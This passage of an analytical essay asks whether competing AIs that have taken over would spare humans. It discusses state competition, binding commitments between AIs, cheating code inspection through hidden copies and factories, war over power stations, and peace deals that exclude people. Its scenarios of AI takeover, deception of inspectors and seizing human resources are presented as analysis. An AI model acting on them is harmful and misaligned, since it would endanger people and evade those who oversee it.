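Two speakers at the July 2025 workshop disagreed about a similar question about human states. Morgan MacInnes, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, presented work with Allan Dafoe on how technology can lead to worse treatment of citizens. According to Schaeffer's notes, MacInnes argued that a society's institutions affect both how well its people live and how well it competes, so competition selects among institutions. A technology that looks harmless can therefore reduce people's welfare if it gives an advantage to states that treat their citizens worse.

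In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dafoe says that a new technology only creates an option, and that military and economic competition then forces groups to take it. If one group gains an advantage by using the technology, the others have to follow or risk losing their resources to that group.

Liam Patell, of the research organization GovAI, replied with a model from evolutionary game theory, which studies how successful strategies spread. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop*, he argued that under certain conditions, such as competition between only two states, some stable outcomes preserve citizens' welfare. *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* calls his talk a direct rebuttal.

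MacInnes argues that competition *can* erode welfare, and Patell argues in a six-minute talk that it doesn't always have to, so their conclusions are compatible. Schaeffer wasn't persuaded by MacInnes, and couldn't tell whether the talk was "full of platitudes" or clearly wrong. The platitude is presumably that pressure sometimes makes states behave badly, and the useful question is how often and how much. MacInnes had already co-written *Anarchy as Architect* (International Studies Quarterly, 2024), a paper on competitive pressure and the internal structure of states, so the workshop talk was part of a longer project.

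The number of competitors could well matter. If two states are watching each other, each knows that the other will soon copy any harsh policy that works, leaving both with unhappier citizens and no advantage. With twenty states, one is more likely to try such a policy anyway, and the others can't easily single out that state for punishment. *Technological Change and the International System* finds, from two hundred years of data, that countries adopt new technology faster when power is less concentrated, apparently because they fear attack or coercion by others. This evidence is indirect, since it concerns technology and not welfare, but it suggests that pressure increases when more powers compete.

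A race between two AIs might therefore be safer for people than a race among ten. But the comparison with states is limited, because states have usually needed their citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gives even a harsh government some reason to keep them alive and reasonably healthy. AIs that have taken over may not need people at all, and an equilibrium that protects citizens could disappear if they stopped being useful.

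### Promises that an AI cannot break

Bostrom considers how a general war for resources might end. He thinks alliances would probably be mixed and shifting, rather than all the eudaemonic agents fighting all the growers. But advanced minds, unlike human allies, might be able to commit themselves permanently to an alliance in a way that others could check, perhaps by scanning each other's minds and controlling their own motives.

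Each new coalition would then bid for agents that hadn't yet joined. Some eudaemonic agents would get good terms from the coalition that went on to win. Since its members could never change their minds, those terms would hold forever, and less efficient agents could survive among more efficient ones. Bostrom thinks this would be a risky way to create what is effectively a singleton, and would use a lot of resources. It would also work only if no weapon in the war killed everybody.

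The same ability would solve the AIs' problem in the two-player game. An AI could change itself so that it had to pause if its rival did, then show the rival its code. Neither would have to trust the other's character. Assadi says that some futurists expect this to be fairly easy for advanced AIs, and quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that sufficiently intelligent agents can probably behave as a single agent. AIs might also be able to use cryptographic methods to prove particular facts without revealing anything else, such as military secrets.

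Assadi isn't convinced, because if future AIs resemble today's machine learning systems, their code may be no easier for them to read or rewrite than our brains are for us. An AI that can't find its own aims in its network can hardly show a rival the part that makes it keep promises. AIs might redesign themselves to be easier to inspect so that others would make deals with them, but nobody knows whether technology will ultimately favor openness or deception.

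Another idea is for rivals to build "treaty bots" together, machines that enforce an agreement without taking orders from either side. But each side will want to leave itself a way around the rules. Assadi's example is the 2015 Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers wrote code that looked innocent to expert judges but secretly did something else. The task that year was to write software for inspecting nuclear weapons under a disarmament treaty. The winning program changed how much data the inspection analyzed, so that an object with very little nuclear material could pass as a real warhead, and a country could have dismantled fakes while keeping its weapons. A stricter programming language might have blocked that trick, though the two sides could still misunderstand what they had agreed to build.

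Another weakness of showing code is that it can prove what one copy of an AI will do, but not that no other copies exist. An AI could let its rival inspect an honest version of itself while a different version ran a hidden factory. For a month's pause, it might be enough to check what the rival's industry is doing, without verifying the rival's intentions.

Timing may be the biggest problem for humans, who could all die before AIs are able to trust each other. Carlsmith hopes for better commitments in a technologically mature civilization, and Bostrom's permanent alliances need tools for reading and controlling minds. People are in danger much earlier, while AIs are still improving quickly and may not understand themselves very well.

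Researchers could already test whether AIs can make binding agreements. They could have AI agents from different companies play the two-player game for real computing resources, let some of them inspect each other's instructions and internal workings, and secretly train a few to cheat. If the inspectors caught nearly all the cheats, even when the cheats knew how the inspections worked, that would be good evidence that such agreements are possible. If well-hidden cheats usually passed, AIs would have to rely on watching behavior. Engineers could test that by trying to hide a growing factory from satellites and timing how long it stays hidden. With a two-week doubling time, an agreement looks workable if the factory is found within a day or so, and very shaky if finding it takes several weeks.

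### If the talks fail

War usually destroys part of what the two sides are fighting over, which gives them a reason to settle. Suppose two evenly matched AIs expect a war to destroy a fifth of the total. Each can expect to get 40% by fighting, so both do better with any settlement that gives each more than that. But if each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each expects 56%, and no settlement can give both that much. Assadi adds that if a settlement gives 60% of the resources to the side with a 60% chance of winning, that side becomes stronger and may soon ask for more.

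AIs that care about the distant future may have only a weak reason to avoid war. A war that wrecked Earth's industry and set everyone back a year would put about one five-billionth of the reachable universe out of reach. If two rival AIs each wanted as much of the universe as possible, they could fail to settle because each overestimated its chance of winning by slightly more than one in ten billion.

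War is also less attractive because both AIs might lose, either to a third competitor or to people who used the chance to shut them down. And an AI with modest aims wouldn't want to gamble. If 10% of the universe would give it nearly everything it wanted, it should much prefer a certain 50% to an even chance of everything or nothing. Assadi cites a similar argument by Ben Garfinkel that people may see less point in fighting over wealth as they become richer, though AIs might not share this psychology.

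If war does come, the tiny fraction of long-run resources needed to spare humans is no longer a good guide to what an AI would do, because it has to think about which side will have more power stations next week. Suppose each of two AIs controls 30% of the world's electricity supply and people control the other 40%. Whichever AI seizes the human share first will be more than twice the size of its rival. On the earlier assumption that an AI twice as large has odds of about 1,000 to 1 of winning, its odds would rise from even to roughly 5,000 to 1. Even an AI that cared quite a lot about humans might seize their share, particularly if it expected its rival to do so otherwise.

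Seizing power stations could kill people indirectly, because hospitals, water pumps and food storage depend on them. Attacks on chip plants and data centers near cities could also kill people. An AI that wanted to protect people wouldn't have time during the fighting to move billions of them into shelters, and its enemy might attack the shelters to make it divert its forces. Disease or radiation released against one side's human allies would also harm people who hadn't chosen that side.

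A war needn't be this deadly for people. Two AIs that fought mainly by breaking into each other's computers might end the war in minutes. Early on, when people still controlled weapons, factories and armies, rival AIs might also compete for people's help, as Bostrom's coalitions compete for new members. That would give people bargaining power, as long as an AI couldn't get the same resources more quickly by force.

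### Peace that leaves people out

Even if AIs make peace, they may not include people in it. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–85, European powers agreed on rules for claiming territory in Africa without inviting any African delegates. They avoided a war with one another but left the people whose land they were dividing worse off. Two AIs could likewise avoid a ruinous fight by agreeing how to divide Earth's sunlight, metals and power stations, including everything people were using.

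An agreement would be most likely to protect people if at least one of the AIs negotiating it wanted it to. If one AI out of five were willing to give up a billionth of its resources, it could compensate the other four for a month's delay and still have most of that billionth left. But it would have to raise the subject, and the others would have to take the offer seriously while they were arguing about much larger things. If none of the five cared about people, and nobody outside the group would compensate them for sparing humans, everyone would die even if the AIs coordinated perfectly.

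The terms would matter as well, because the 10,000-person shelter described earlier would be enough to keep a promise to preserve the human species.
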